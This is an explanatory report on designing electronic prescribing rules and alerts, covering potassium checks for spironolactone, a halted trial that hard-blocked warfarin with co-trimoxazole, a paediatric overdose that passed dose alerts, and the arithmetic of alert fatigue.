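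The pharmacy professors Horn and Hansten conclude in *Prescriber response to drug drug interaction alerts in high risk patients* that displaying the results is probably not enough. They suggest stronger warnings for potentially fatal interactions and a more active role for pharmacists. That seems right for patients whose potassium is already high. But low compliance does not prove that 85 per cent of the decisions were bad, because a doctor who prescribes both drugs and arranges a follow-up blood test may have dealt with the danger.

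The rule can also check blood results, so that a warning appears only when the patient is at risk. Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, wrote rules of this kind for eight interactions. On past records from one hospital, the rules could have cut interrupting warnings by more than half. This result does not show whether doctors would pay more attention to the remaining warnings.

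### An emergency at 6.8

The fifth patient arrives in the emergency department with a potassium of 6.8. The doctor orders calcium, which briefly protects the heart, and insulin with glucose to lower the potassium. The one-line rule again does not run, because the spironolactone was ordered earlier. Unless someone remembers to cancel that order, a nurse may give the next dose in the morning.

The rule therefore has to run when a result arrives and act on existing orders. It also must not make the doctor answer a warning before ordering insulin, since that would delay the treatment.

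Two hours later potassium is 5.3. The sample is fresh and undamaged, and the one-line rule would allow spironolactone again. But insulin has only moved the potassium into cells, and over the next few hours much of it can come back out. Whoever writes the rule could try making it ignore results for a set time after insulin, but it is simpler to leave the decision to a person.

```
WHEN a potassium above 6.0 arrives:
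    SUSPEND any active spironolactone order and CALL a clinician
    do not interrupt orders for emergency treatment
    keep the suspension until a clinician lifts it
```

This clashes with the exception for damaged samples. If the laboratory marks the 6.8 as haemolysed, one part of the rule treats the level as unknown and another suspends the drug. The rule should give priority to the suspension, because a missed dose does little harm and a real 6.8 can kill within hours.

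### A patient who needs more potassium

The last patient takes the diuretic furosemide, which makes the kidneys lose potassium, and has a potassium level of 2.9. Spironolactone may help because it reduces that loss, although it works too slowly to replace potassium treatment. The one-line rule correctly allows the order.

The revised rule gets this case wrong. The patient started potassium tablets last week, and their potassium level has risen from 2.3 to 2.9. That is a rise of more than 0.5 within 14 days, so the rule sends the order to a clinician and delays a drug that could help. The rule handled this case correctly before the change that protected the patient at 5.2.

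McDonagh and colleagues list potassium tablets among the interactions to look out for with spironolactone. But in their advice on diuretics, they suggest adding spironolactone or a related drug, and potassium supplements, when potassium is low. A rule based only on the interaction list would block a combination that the same document supports.

```
apply the limit on rises only when potassium is above 4.5
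IF potassium is below 3.5:
    ALLOW spironolactone together with potassium supplements
    REQUEST a new test within days
    when potassium returns to normal, ASK whether to stop the supplement
```

Low potassium is not rare in heart failure. The British Journal of Cardiology's *Heart failure module 6* (2024), a training course sponsored by Novartis, reports it in 1.7 per cent of patients with chronic heart failure, and levels above 5.5 in 2.6 per cent. In acute heart failure, low potassium is slightly more common than high potassium, at 4.9 against 4.4 per cent.

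A hospital can guard against this kind of breakage by keeping all six patients as test cases and running every new version of the rule on them. The tests would have caught this problem, though they only catch problems that somebody has already thought of.

### Units and rules that go out of date

The one-line rule used a single number. The revised version also needs the date of the result, whether the sample was marked as haemolysed, an earlier result with its date, the patient's kidney function, a medication list that includes prescriptions from other clinics, and a record of whether a clinician has suspended the drug. Any of these can be missing or wrong.

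Mistakes with units often cause errors that go unnoticed. Potassium carries little risk because its value is the same in mmol/L and mEq/L, but the value for creatinine changes with the unit. The level at which doctors should halve spironolactone is 221 in micromoles per litre, which European laboratories often use, and 2.5 in milligrams per decilitre, the usual American unit. If a rule uses 221 as its limit and receives American results, a patient with severe kidney failure and a creatinine of 6 will appear to be far below the limit, and the rule will give no warning. The opposite mistake, a limit of 2.5 with European results, would trigger the rule for practically every patient, so staff would soon notice it. The rule should therefore check the unit along with the number and reject results in any unit it does not recognise.

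Rules can also go out of date when guidelines change. Guideline Central (2026), a site that summarises medical guidelines, compares the new European heart failure guideline with the 2021 version. The starting dose of spironolactone has changed from 25 mg to 12.5 to 25 mg, so an old dose check could reject a correct order as too low. The new guideline adds finerenone, which a rule naming only spironolactone and eplerenone would miss. Doctors should now raise doses at least every one to two weeks, whereas the 2021 advice for spironolactone was to consider an increase after four to eight weeks. Blood tests scheduled for the slower pace would lag behind the dose increases. The new guideline also drops the "mildly reduced" ejection fraction category, which some rules may use as a condition.

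Copying limits from a summary can also copy its errors. In Guideline Central's table, the target dose of candesartan, another heart failure drug, goes from 32 mg in 2021 to 31 mg in 2026. The 31 is almost certainly a typing error, because a standard tablet contains 32 mg. If a programmer set the maximum dose at 31 mg, the software would block that tablet.

Hospitals in different countries may need different rules for the same patient. The European Society of Cardiology now gives its strongest recommendation to spironolactone's drug class in chronic heart failure, whatever the ejection fraction. In the United States, Guideline Central's *Heart Failure* (2022) lists only a weak recommendation for patients with a preserved ejection fraction, and HCPLive (2026) reports that new American advice from July still works within that 2022 guideline. The potassium limit for starting treatment also varies.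 *High-Complexity Questions and Their Answers for Everyday Heart Failure* sets it at 4.7 rather than 5.0 for patients with a preserved ejection fraction.

Each rule needs an owner who checks it when a guideline changes, and a review date in case the owner leaves. Without them, the old version keeps running and nothing on the screen shows that it is out of date.

### Estimating the rise

A single cut-off does not account for how much a drug is likely to raise potassium. Nelson Wang, a cardiologist at The George Institute for Global Health, and his colleagues published a free calculator that addresses this in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They built it by pooling individual data from 38,753 patients in nine heart failure trials, according to DAIC's *New Heart Failure Calculator Could Help Increase Uptake of Heart Failure Medicines* (2026). A doctor enters the patient's age, sex, body mass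 index, blood pressure, kidney function, potassium and history of heart failure admissions, then picks a combination from five classes of drug. The calculator estimates the change in blood pressure, kidney function and potassium.

epocrates' *New tool predicts side effects that stall heart failure treatment* (2026) reports that potassium rose by an average of about 0.2 to 0.35 mmol/L over the first two to 12 weeks on the recommended combinations. The same combinations cut the risk of worsening heart failure by 31 to 61 per cent compared with standard care. A patient who starts at 4.4 mmol/L could expect a level of roughly 4.6 to 4.75, while one who starts at 5.2 could expect 5.4 to 5.55. A rule could apply its limit to that expected level and require an earlier blood test for the second patient.

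The estimates matched the results of four other trials with 1,016 patients. But the model adds up the effects of the separate drug classes, so its estimates for combinations no trial tested are extrapolations. Trial participants may also differ from ordinary patients, for example in how often they have blood tests.

An average rise is also a poor guide to the largest rises, and a safety rule has to catch the patients who have them. The calculator's inputs leave out most of what went wrong for the six patients. It takes a single potassium value, with no trend or haemolysis mark, and its drug list does not include co-trimoxazole. It would give the patient whose potassium rose quickly from 4.4 to 5.2 the same forecast as a similar patient who has been stable at 5.2 for years. The calculator is useful for deciding whether to start treatment, but a hospital would still need the other checks.

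### The harm of stopping

The American College of Cardiology's *Beyond Steroidal MRAs* (2026) gives figures from the American part of TOPCAT, a trial of spironolactone in heart failure with preserved ejection fraction. Potassium rose above 5.5 in 25.2 per cent of patients on spironolactone and 8.9 per cent on placebo. A rule that stopped the drug above that level would have stopped it at some point for a quarter of the patients taking it. Judging by the placebo group, about a third of those patients would have passed 5.5 without the drug.

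Those patients may have had little to lose. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Finds No Significant Benefit of Spironolactone in HFpEF or HFmrEF* (2026) describes a trial in which spironolactone did not significantly reduce hospital admissions for heart failure or cardiovascular deaths over 24 months in patients with a preserved or mildly reduced ejection fraction. The trial also raised safety concerns in older patients. The case for the drug is much stronger in patients with a reduced ejection fraction. *Cardiorenal Syndrome*, a 2026 review, notes that the drugs most likely to raise potassium also have the greatest survival benefit. It adds that current guidelines reserve stopping them for cases where doctors have dealt with reversible causes and explored alternatives, such as a potassium binder, a drug that traps potassium in the gut.

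Undertreatment is already common. epocrates cites registry data showing that only about 2 per cent of eligible patients receive all four recommended types of heart failure drug. In the registry study *Management of patients with heart failure at high risk of hyperkalaemia*, fewer than one in three patients received the best treatment with these drugs for most of the follow-up.

In the same registry, patients did worse after an episode of high potassium, which is a reason not to dismiss it. The potassium may not have been the cause, because sicker patients are more likely to have both high potassium and a bad outcome. McDonagh and colleagues note that levels above 6.0 were uncommon in two major trials but have been more common in ordinary practice.

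The two harms also differ in speed, since a potassium of 6.8 can kill within hours, while the harm from missing spironolactone builds up over months. This favours a hard stop above 6.0, because a two-day pause does little damage. The stop must come with a date for a repeat test, however, because a pause that nobody reviews can become permanent. Between 5.5 and 6.0, a soft stop that proposes halving the dose and orders a blood test fits the evidence better than a block, at least for patients with a reduced ejection fraction.

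## The trial that blocked warfarin with co-trimoxazole

Blocking a prescription can do harm before anyone reviews the block. A patient can usually go two days without spironolactone, but an antibiotic for a dangerous infection may have to start the same day. In August 2006, two hospitals in Philadelphia began a randomised trial of a block that stopped doctors from combining the antibiotic co-trimoxazole with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The block changed prescribing far more than the hospitals' usual practice did, but an ethics board stopped the trial after four patients had gone without a drug they needed.

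### Why the two drugs clash

Doctors prescribe warfarin for people with a mechanical heart valve, some irregular heartbeats, or a clot in the leg or lung. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause bleeding in the gut or brain. *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin*, a Swedish register study, links the frequent serious bleeding on warfarin to the narrow margin between too little and too much, and describes interactions with other drugs as a major risk factor. Doctors adjust the dose using a blood test, the INR, which compares the patient's clotting time with a normal one. The usual target is 2 to 3.

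The sulfamethoxazole in co-trimoxazole slows the liver enzyme that breaks down the more potent form of warfarin. If the warfarin dose stays the same, the drug builds up over several days and the INR rises. Brian Strom, who led the trial at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn Medicine that the interaction was "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

A doctor can often manage the danger by lowering the warfarin dose and testing the INR frequently, or can choose another antibiotic. The case for a block depended on another antibiotic being available. *Optimizing Use of Drugs*, a set of slides from Strom's research centre, CCEB, states this assumption, saying that an infection is rarely sensitive to only one antibiotic. That is true of most infections, but co-trimoxazole is the first choice for both treating and preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, which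 attacks people with weakened immune systems.

### How the block worked

The hospitals' pharmacists already phoned to warn about bleeding when a doctor ordered both drugs. Even so, CCEB counted 166 inpatients who received the combination in the 2003–04 financial year. Strom's team therefore changed the ordering software to block the combination. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, a window appeared if a doctor ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once.

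*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reproduces the message, which described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A doctor with an urgent need had to phone the hospital pharmacy. Doctors could get past the message without phoning only by entering the prevention of Pneumocystis pneumonia as the reason for the order. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop". In practice, it was a soft stop for orders giving that reason and a hard stop for all others, which needed a pharmacist's approval.

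The message did not cover patients who urgently needed warfarin. It told a doctor ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic, after which the order would go through. That was poor advice for a patient with a mechanical valve and an infection that only co-trimoxazole would treat well.

The researchers gave each of 1,981 resident physicians and nurse practitioners a random number, ranked the list and assigned the first half to the block. They included 1,971 people in the final analysis. Clinicians in the control group saw no window and got the usual phone call from a pharmacist, so the trial compared an on-screen block with a phone call. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) describes the control as a "less stringent warning", which makes it sound like a soft stop on the screen.

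Randomising clinicians had a drawback, because one patient could have doctors from both groups. If the software blocked an order from a doctor in the intervention group in the afternoon, a doctor in the control group could still enter it that night.

### Fewer repeat orders

Clinicians entered 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs during the trial. The researchers counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the refused drug within ten minutes. For the control group, the ten minutes began when the window would have appeared.

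| | Block | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in the group | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians with at least one alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients concerned | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

With the block, clinicians reordered after 42.8 per cent of alerts, about half the 86.5 per cent in the control group. Strom and Schinnar report that the block made clinicians 88 per cent less likely to reorder, which overstates the effect because 88 per cent is the reduction in the odds. The odds of reordering were 83 to 111 (0.75) with the block and 128 to 20 (6.4) in the control group, which gives an odds ratio of 0.12.

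Halving reorders is still a large effect for a drug-interaction warning. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), a companion trial, tested a less restrictive alert for warfarin combined with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians had to respond to it but could still go ahead with the order. They did not go ahead after 25 per cent of these alerts, compared with 28 per cent of the ordinary passive ones.

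The ten-minute limit makes the block look more effective than it was. In the control group, a pharmacist had to notice an order before phoning the doctor about it. If the call came half an hour later, the trial recorded a failure even if the doctor then changed the prescription. The trial also counted the block as successful if the doctor answered a pager and forgot about the order.

The measure may also have understated the block's effect. Warfarin was the reordered drug in 78 of the 83 failures in the block group, according to HealthExec. Read literally, the definition would count it as a failure if a doctor stopped the antibiotic, as the message instructed, and then reordered warfarin. Counting the patients who received both drugs would have avoided these problems.

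Clinicians' compliance also fell steadily after the first three months, although the two groups still differed at the end. The comparison depends on the 100 clinicians who had an alert, because the other 1,871 never ordered the combination.

### Four delayed patients

The university's ethics board had at first objected to the trial. Its members were so sure the block would work that they thought it might be wrong to leave half the clinicians without it. They approved the trial on condition that someone check every month for unintended consequences.

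Those checks found four patients in the block group whose treatment was delayed or missed. One received co-trimoxazole three days late. Another, who was critically ill, did not get co-trimoxazole to prevent infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The board ended the trial on 13 February 2007, less than a month before it was due to finish.

The rule used only the patient's drug orders and, for one exception, the reason for the antibiotic. Strom and Schinnar do not give the four patients' diagnoses, but a doctor treating the patient who waited three days would also have considered which germ was causing the infection, which other drugs would kill it and whether the patient was allergic to any of them. For the patient who needed protection against infection, the important fact was how well the immune system was working.

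The rule did not account for why the patient took warfarin. The drug's effect lasts for days, so missing one dose matters little to most people, but missing three can leave someone with a mechanical valve poorly protected against clots. Warfarin also takes several days to work fully again after a restart. A longer rule could have looked up some of the missing facts, such as laboratory results on the germ, but others may have been recorded only in a free-text note or known only to the doctor.

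Missing information was only part of the problem, because the doctors could have phoned the pharmacists. In International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, Strom says the doctors probably got distracted partway through the order and never called. The pharmacists may therefore never have had the chance to approve these orders.

The researchers searched the four patients' records and found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Still, delays affected four of 52 patients, about one in 13, which is a high rate for a safety measure. David Bates, a Boston physician who wrote an editorial on the trial, was most worried about the two patients who needed co-trimoxazole. He judged that going without the best drug was a greater risk to them than the interaction with warfarin.

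### Bleeds that nobody counted

The researchers checked monthly for delays but did not count bleeds. Strom and Schinnar accept that the benefits may or may not have outweighed the harms, and that finding out would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs. The trial provided an estimate for wrong blocks but not for missed dangers, and both are needed to weigh one against the other.

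Counting bleeds would probably not have shown whether the block prevented them, because the trial was so small. If one in 20 patients on both drugs had a serious bleed, there would be two or three bleeds among 52 patients, and a block that halved that number would prevent about one. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

The board's decision was reasonable even without a count of bleeds, because the hospitals could return to the pharmacist's phone call, which let the patient's treatment continue while two people discussed it. But the four delays do not prove that the block did more harm than good. None of them led to a known injury, and preventing even one brain haemorrhage would be a large benefit.

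The hospitals went back to phone calls. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year still received warfarin with co-trimoxazole, and that the combination was sometimes justified, for instance in patients with HIV.

### Other ways to build the block

Adding exceptions would have helped at most two of the four patients, because the other two needed warfarin. The rule already had an exception for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, which clinicians used only seven times. It may well have applied to the critically ill patient, because preventing this pneumonia is the usual reason for giving co-trimoxazole preventively. If so, the patient went without the drug despite the exception. The message that Strom and Schinnar reproduce does not mention this exception, although CCEB's slides state that the window listed the exceptions. A second exception, for treating infections that respond poorly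 to other antibiotics, might have spared another patient a three-day wait.

A faster approval route looks more promising, and Strom suggested that a less complicated process could reduce the delays. The simplest change would be to have the pharmacist phone the doctor. The software could hold the order and page the pharmacist, so a busy doctor would not have to remember to call.

Requiring an inconvenient phone call to override a block can be a good idea, depending on what is blocked. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) describes a programme in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They phoned after only 3 per cent of the blocks, and the programme avoided costs of $183,586 over two years. The programme was meant to make doctors give up on duplicate tests, but a doctor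 who gives up on an antibiotic may leave an infection untreated.

The default matters most, because people forget. Under the block, a patient whose doctor did nothing more went without the drug. Under the phone-call system, the same patient received both drugs. Since the INR takes days to climb, a patient whose INR is in range can usually take both for a day at little extra risk. A rule could use that day for the review:

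```
WHEN a patient has orders for both warfarin and co-trimoxazole:
    IF the INR is above target OR the patient is bleeding:
        HOLD the warfarin and CALL a clinician now
    OTHERWISE:
        ALLOW both drugs for 24 hours
        REQUEST an INR test every day
        PAGE a pharmacist to review the combination
    IF nobody has reviewed it after 24 hours:
        CALL the senior doctor, but do not cancel either drug
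```

This version would probably have avoided all four delays, though nobody tested it in the trial. It would also leave more patients on both drugs, and some of them could bleed if the daily tests lapsed.

Another option is to warn the doctor before they choose a drug. Horng and colleagues put a red highlight around the checkbox of anything already ordered during the same emergency visit. Unintended duplicate orders fell by 49 per cent for laboratory tests and 40 per cent for scans. Duplicate drug orders, which were already rare, did not clearly change. A similar mark beside co-trimoxazole for patients on warfarin would not delay anyone, but the study provides no evidence that it would prevent the combination.

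### Studies that looked at patients

Researchers have seldom checked how blocks affect patients. Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that care delivery improved in 11 of the 15 studies that measured it. Only half of the studies that measured patients' health found a benefit, such as fewer clots in trauma patients or fewer allergic reactions to drugs.

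Four of the studies compared hard stops with soft stops, and three favoured the hard stop. None compared how often each kind of stop harmed patients. It is therefore unknown whether a soft stop would have prevented the delays in Philadelphia, or how many bleeds it would have allowed.

The review also found that some clinicians work around hard stops. In one study, they avoided a note template because it required them to record the purpose of chemotherapy. In another, the researchers suspected that staff entered false values to stay below the threshold for a block. A long list of exceptions could encourage similar workarounds, since a doctor in a hurry can pick whichever reason lets the order through. The warfarin trial showed little sign of this, as clinicians gave the Pneumocystis reason only seven times in six months.

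In the wider review of prescribing alerts by Bell and colleagues, seven studies found better patient outcomes, such as fewer falls, less kidney damage and shorter hospital stays. One was a Dutch randomised trial of interaction alerts tailored to intensive care, in which doctors prescribed fewer high-risk combinations and patients spent less time there. Careful interaction alerts can therefore help patients, but results across studies are mixed. Interaction alerts improved prescribing in five of the ten studies where the reviewers could isolate their effect, compared with nine of 11 for alerts that used laboratory results.

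Of the other four studies that measured outcomes, two found no significant difference and one was the warfarin trial. In the fourth, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery. The researchers considered the increase acceptable. Researchers detected these infections, like the delays in Philadelphia, only because they tracked patients as well as orders.

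## An overdose that passed the alerts, and alert fatigue

A soft stop would not have delayed treatment for the four patients in Philadelphia, because their doctors could have dismissed it. But doctors can dismiss a correct warning just as quickly. In 2013 a 16-year-old boy at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) swallowed 38½ co-trimoxazole tablets instead of one, after a doctor and a pharmacist had each dismissed a warning about the dose. Robert Wachter, then chief of hospital medicine at UCSF, centred his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor* on the case.

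### How one tablet became 38½

The boy had NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections and bowel problems, and had come in for a routine colonoscopy. According to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), he was due a single dose of co-trimoxazole with his evening medicines.

Doctors usually calculate children's doses by weight, so the ordering screen accepted either milligrams or milligrams per kilogram. Salber (2015), in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, traces the error to a correction made by the resident, a doctor in training. She had first ordered the drug in milligrams per kilogram, and a pharmacist then told her the dose should be 160 mg, which is one tablet. She typed 160, but the software kept the earlier unit, so the order became 160 mg for every kilogram of the boy's weight.

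HIStalk's *Morning Headlines 4/2/15* (2015) gives the total as 6,160 mg, which implies a body weight of 38.5 kg and, at the mistaken dose of one tablet per kilogram, 38.5 tablets. The 160 mg in each tablet counts only the trimethoprim. Each tablet also contains 800 mg of sulfamethoxazole, so the boy took about 31 grams of that as well.

The software detected the overdose. In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter recounts that the doctor clicked out of a warning on her screen and the pharmacist did the same with another. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) reports from one of his talks that the numbers looked right at the cross-check and nobody noticed the wrong unit. The wrong unit is easy to miss when one expects to see the number 160.

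The order then went to a robot, which packed the tablets in sealed packets with barcodes. A pharmacy worker counting out 38½ tablets by hand would probably have questioned the order.

The nurse had doubts. She had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a ward she did not know. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) describes how she thought of checking with the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. She scanned a packet, and the screen confirmed the dose. The boy didn't object because his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the colonoscopy. Later he felt anxious, slightly confused and "numb all over". He then had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but recovered.

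The robot had filled the order correctly, and the barcode scan worked as designed, confirming that the tablets matched the order. Checks of this kind catch a wrong tablet or a wrong patient, but they can't catch a wrong order, because they compare everything else with the order. By the time the tablets reached the ward, the only independent check left was the nurse's own sense of a normal dose, which she ignored because of the scan. Wachter told GBH that staff trust the computer over their own judgement because they have grown used to it "being righter than we are".

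This habit was already known as automation complacency. In *A Weighty Mistake*, a March 2013 commentary on a weight-based dosing error, Bokser warns that computerised ordering can lead staff to check less carefully because they assume the computer has already checked.

Wachter explained in his talk that a doctor writing by hand would have put down the drug, the number of pills and how often to take them. Few doctors would write "38½ tablets" without noticing the mistake. But paper orders lead to many other errors, such as illegible handwriting and missed allergies, and Wachter told GBH that he still thinks computers make care safer on balance.

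### The missing hard stop

The ordering software did not block this dose. A maximum dose for co-trimoxazole would have been easy to set. The highest doses in ordinary use are for Pneumocystis pneumonia, at up to 20 mg of trimethoprim per kilogram a day, split into three or four doses. For a 100 kg patient, that is at most about 670 mg of trimethoprim per dose.

```
WHEN a doctor orders co-trimoxazole:
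    IF one dose contains more than 1,000 mg of trimethoprim:
        BLOCK the order
```

This rule allows every standard treatment and blocks the boy's dose, which was more than six times the limit. It requires no blood result or diagnosis. Like the ban on potassium ampoules, it prevents an action that benefits practically nobody. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices makes the general case for such limits in *Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops*.

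Hospitals still have reasons to hesitate before turning dose warnings into hard stops. PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* summarises a study of intensive care doctors who overrode maximum-dose warnings. The researchers judged almost 90 per cent of these overrides clinically appropriate. Hard stops at the same limits would have blocked about nine justified doses for every unjustified one. The drug involved most often was insulin, which some patients need at several times the usual dose.

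A children's hospital faces a further difficulty because its patients range from premature babies who weigh less than a kilogram to teenagers who weigh more than many adults. Some have rare diseases or are in trials that use unusual doses, so the nurse's guess about a research programme was reasonable. A doctor there whose orders were repeatedly blocked would soon ask for the blocks to be removed.

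Most of this difficulty comes from using one limit for two purposes. A limit set just above the usual maximum catches moderate overdoses, but it also catches many doses that doctors chose deliberately. If the hospital keeps that limit as a soft stop and adds a hard stop at several times the usual maximum, the hard stop will almost never block a deliberate order. Insulin may need its own limit or no limit at all.

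Another option is to make a warning harder to dismiss by accident. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes paediatric ordering software that requires the doctor to retype an out-of-range dose before the order can proceed. The developers preferred this to asking for a reason, because a doctor may have a good reason to exceed the limit and still mistype the number.

Making the doctor retype her original entry would probably not have helped the boy, because the error was in the unit and she would have typed the same correct number, 160. Asking her to type the calculated total would have worked better, because she would have had to enter 6,160 mg or 38.5 tablets for a patient who was meant to get one tablet.

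Dose warnings generally seem to help. Bell and colleagues found better prescribing in six of the seven studies where they could isolate the effect of dose-range checks. But those results come mostly from ordinary dosing errors, and a fortyfold overdose is so rare that a study of one hospital could easily include none.

### How many warnings clinicians see

The doctor and the pharmacist look less careless given how many other warnings they had to deal with. UCSF's doctors got about 30,000 pop-up warnings in a month and its pharmacists 160,000, according to Wachter. WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine* quotes him giving a range of 30,000 to 40,000 for the doctors. The two warnings about the boy's dose were among roughly 190,000 a month.

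Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows when most warnings are irrelevant. Clinicians learn that clicking a warning away usually does no harm. After a few hundred repetitions, many click before reading the text, and they treat a rare serious warning like all the others. Wachter argues that an unnecessary warning is dangerous because it makes people less likely to pay attention to the next one, and that hospitals are wrong to regard dismissed warnings as harmless.

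Bedside monitors add to the problem. *Alert Fatigue*, a short guide to the subject, cites a 2014 study in which the monitors on 66 adult intensive care beds produced more than 2 million alerts in a month, and gives the rate as 187 per patient per day. But 2 million alerts over 66 beds is about 1,000 per bed per day, so the 187 probably counts only audible alerts. That would be about one every eight minutes. Wachter mentions one every six or seven minutes in UCSF's intensive care, where a nurse told him that she would only be really worried if the alarms stopped.

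Many warnings have nothing to do with the patient's safety. Chien, Chin and colleagues (2021), in *A novel method to retrieve alerts*, recorded every interruptive alert at a 726-bed teaching hospital in Taipei over about eight months. They sorted the 1,625,341 alerts by message text into 1,474 categories. Two physicians classified each of the 100 most frequent categories, which made up 97 per cent of the alerts, as clinical or administrative.

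Administrative messages made up 80 per cent of the alerts, although the researchers had expected most to be clinical. The most common was a prompt to confirm a cancellation, followed by an error message about the reader for patients' insurance cards. Another was a notice that the printer had failed. The largest group of clinical alerts concerned vaccines, mainly reminders that the patient qualified for a free flu shot. Warnings about an inappropriate dose made up 0.7 per cent of the classified alerts, and warnings about drug interactions only 0.1 per cent.

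Dose warnings at the hospital appeared in the same kind of window as the message about the printer. About 160 physicians saw 4,800 patients a day and closed an average of two windows per patient. A doctor could work for two days without seeing a dose warning, while closing more than a hundred other windows.

### Why accurate checks still produce false warnings

Deleting the printer messages would help, but even a hospital that shows only clinical warnings can get far more false warnings than true ones. Suppose its doctors place 10,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous. A check with 90 per cent sensitivity catches nine of the ten. If its specificity is 95 per cent, it also gives a warning for 5 per cent of the 9,990 safe orders, which is about 500.

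| | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 9 | 9 |
| False warnings | about 500 | about 50 |
| Dangerous orders missed | 1 | 1 |
| Positive predictive value | 1.8% | 15% |

A developer could truthfully call the first check 95 per cent accurate, even though 98 of every 100 warnings it shows doctors are wrong. Raising the specificity to 99.5 per cent removes nine-tenths of the false warnings, so that about one warning in seven is correct. For half the warnings to be correct, the specificity would have to be about 99.9 per cent.

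The ratio of false to correct warnings rises as dangerous orders become rarer. If only one order in 10,000 is dangerous, the check with 95 per cent specificity gives more than 500 false warnings for each correct one. A limit set at several times the usual maximum dose avoids this problem, even though massive overdoses are very rare, because almost no safe order comes near that limit.

Fatigue changes which check is better. Suppose doctors act on a third of the correct warnings when they see more than 500 warnings, and on two-thirds when they see about 60. The first check then prevents three dangerous orders and the second prevents six, although both detect nine. A third version with 99.5 per cent specificity might detect only seven of the ten, but it would still prevent between four and five, more than the first check. These response rates are invented, and real ones surely vary between hospitals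 and drugs. But the example shows how a hospital can prevent more harm with a check that detects fewer dangerous orders, if doctors act on more of its warnings.

### Justified and harmful overrides

Override rates are high nearly everywhere. Chien and colleagues cite a range of 49 to 96 per cent from earlier research. U.S. Pharmacist's *Technology Is a Double-Edged Sword* describes an older study in which 3.5 million prescriptions triggered 233,537 safety alerts, nearly all of them for drug interactions. Doctors overrode more than 90 per cent of the interaction alerts and 77 per cent of the allergy alerts.

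A high override rate does not by itself show that anything is wrong. With the 95 per cent check in the table, a doctor who judged every warning perfectly would still override 98 per cent of them, and with the better check, 85 per cent. Telling good overrides from bad ones requires reviewing what the doctor knew at the time and what happened to the patient. The intensive care study did this for dose warnings, and the remaining 10 per cent or so of its overrides are the ones to worry about.

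Doctors' own reasons for overriding an alert can also help. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure at 15 primary care clinics in a US hospital network. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart. For most patients, it proposed starting or increasing an ACE inhibitor or a closely related drug such as losartan, both of which raise potassium, and the accompanying blood test was already ticked. The researchers call the alert a hard stop, but it is a soft stop in this report's terms because doctors could override it by giving a reason.

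Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, or 59.6 per cent, and postponed another 14.6 per cent to the next visit. The most common reasons were that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the drug with the patient, all sensible steps before prescribing. Some of the typed comments recorded facts the alert had not included, such as a previous severe reaction to an ACE inhibitor or a history of high potassium. One doctor had raised the dose of a different drug because the patient's potassium was already elevated.

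Other comments were about the alerts' timing. One doctor had not met the patient yet, and another asked in capital letters to have an alert removed because it stopped the visit from starting.

But the alert worked. In its randomised trial, 49.9 per cent of patients whose doctors saw it received treatment in line with its advice, compared with 34.6 per cent under usual care, and their blood pressure fell further. Many doctors apparently dismissed the alert, thought about the advice and placed the order later outside the alert. A hospital that looked only at the override rate would have wrongly concluded that doctors were ignoring the advice.

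Doctors can also accept an alert by mistake. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor seems to have ordered the proposed drug by accident. In one, a patient noticed losartan on the visit summary and wrote that they had never taken it. The doctor only had to confirm a ready-made order, so alert fatigue could lead to an unwanted prescription as easily as to a missed warning.

### Cutting and ranking the warnings

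The simplest remedy is to switch off the useless alerts. KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders* describes a children's hospital where doctors had come to override almost every alert. They missed a relevant alert among many irrelevant ones, and a patient received a drug that caused a potentially lethal reaction. Staff caught the mistake in time. Afterwards a team of pharmacists, doctors and other clinicians reviewed what was triggering the alerts and turned off those they considered unnecessary.

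Many dose warnings for children can be cut in this way. Hospitals usually buy their dose limits from a drug database, and with every default limit switched on, the software can show a warning on about one order in eight. A hospital can turn off warnings about doses that are too low and warnings caused only by missing information. It can also allow a single dose to exceed the listed maximum by up to 25 per cent without a warning.

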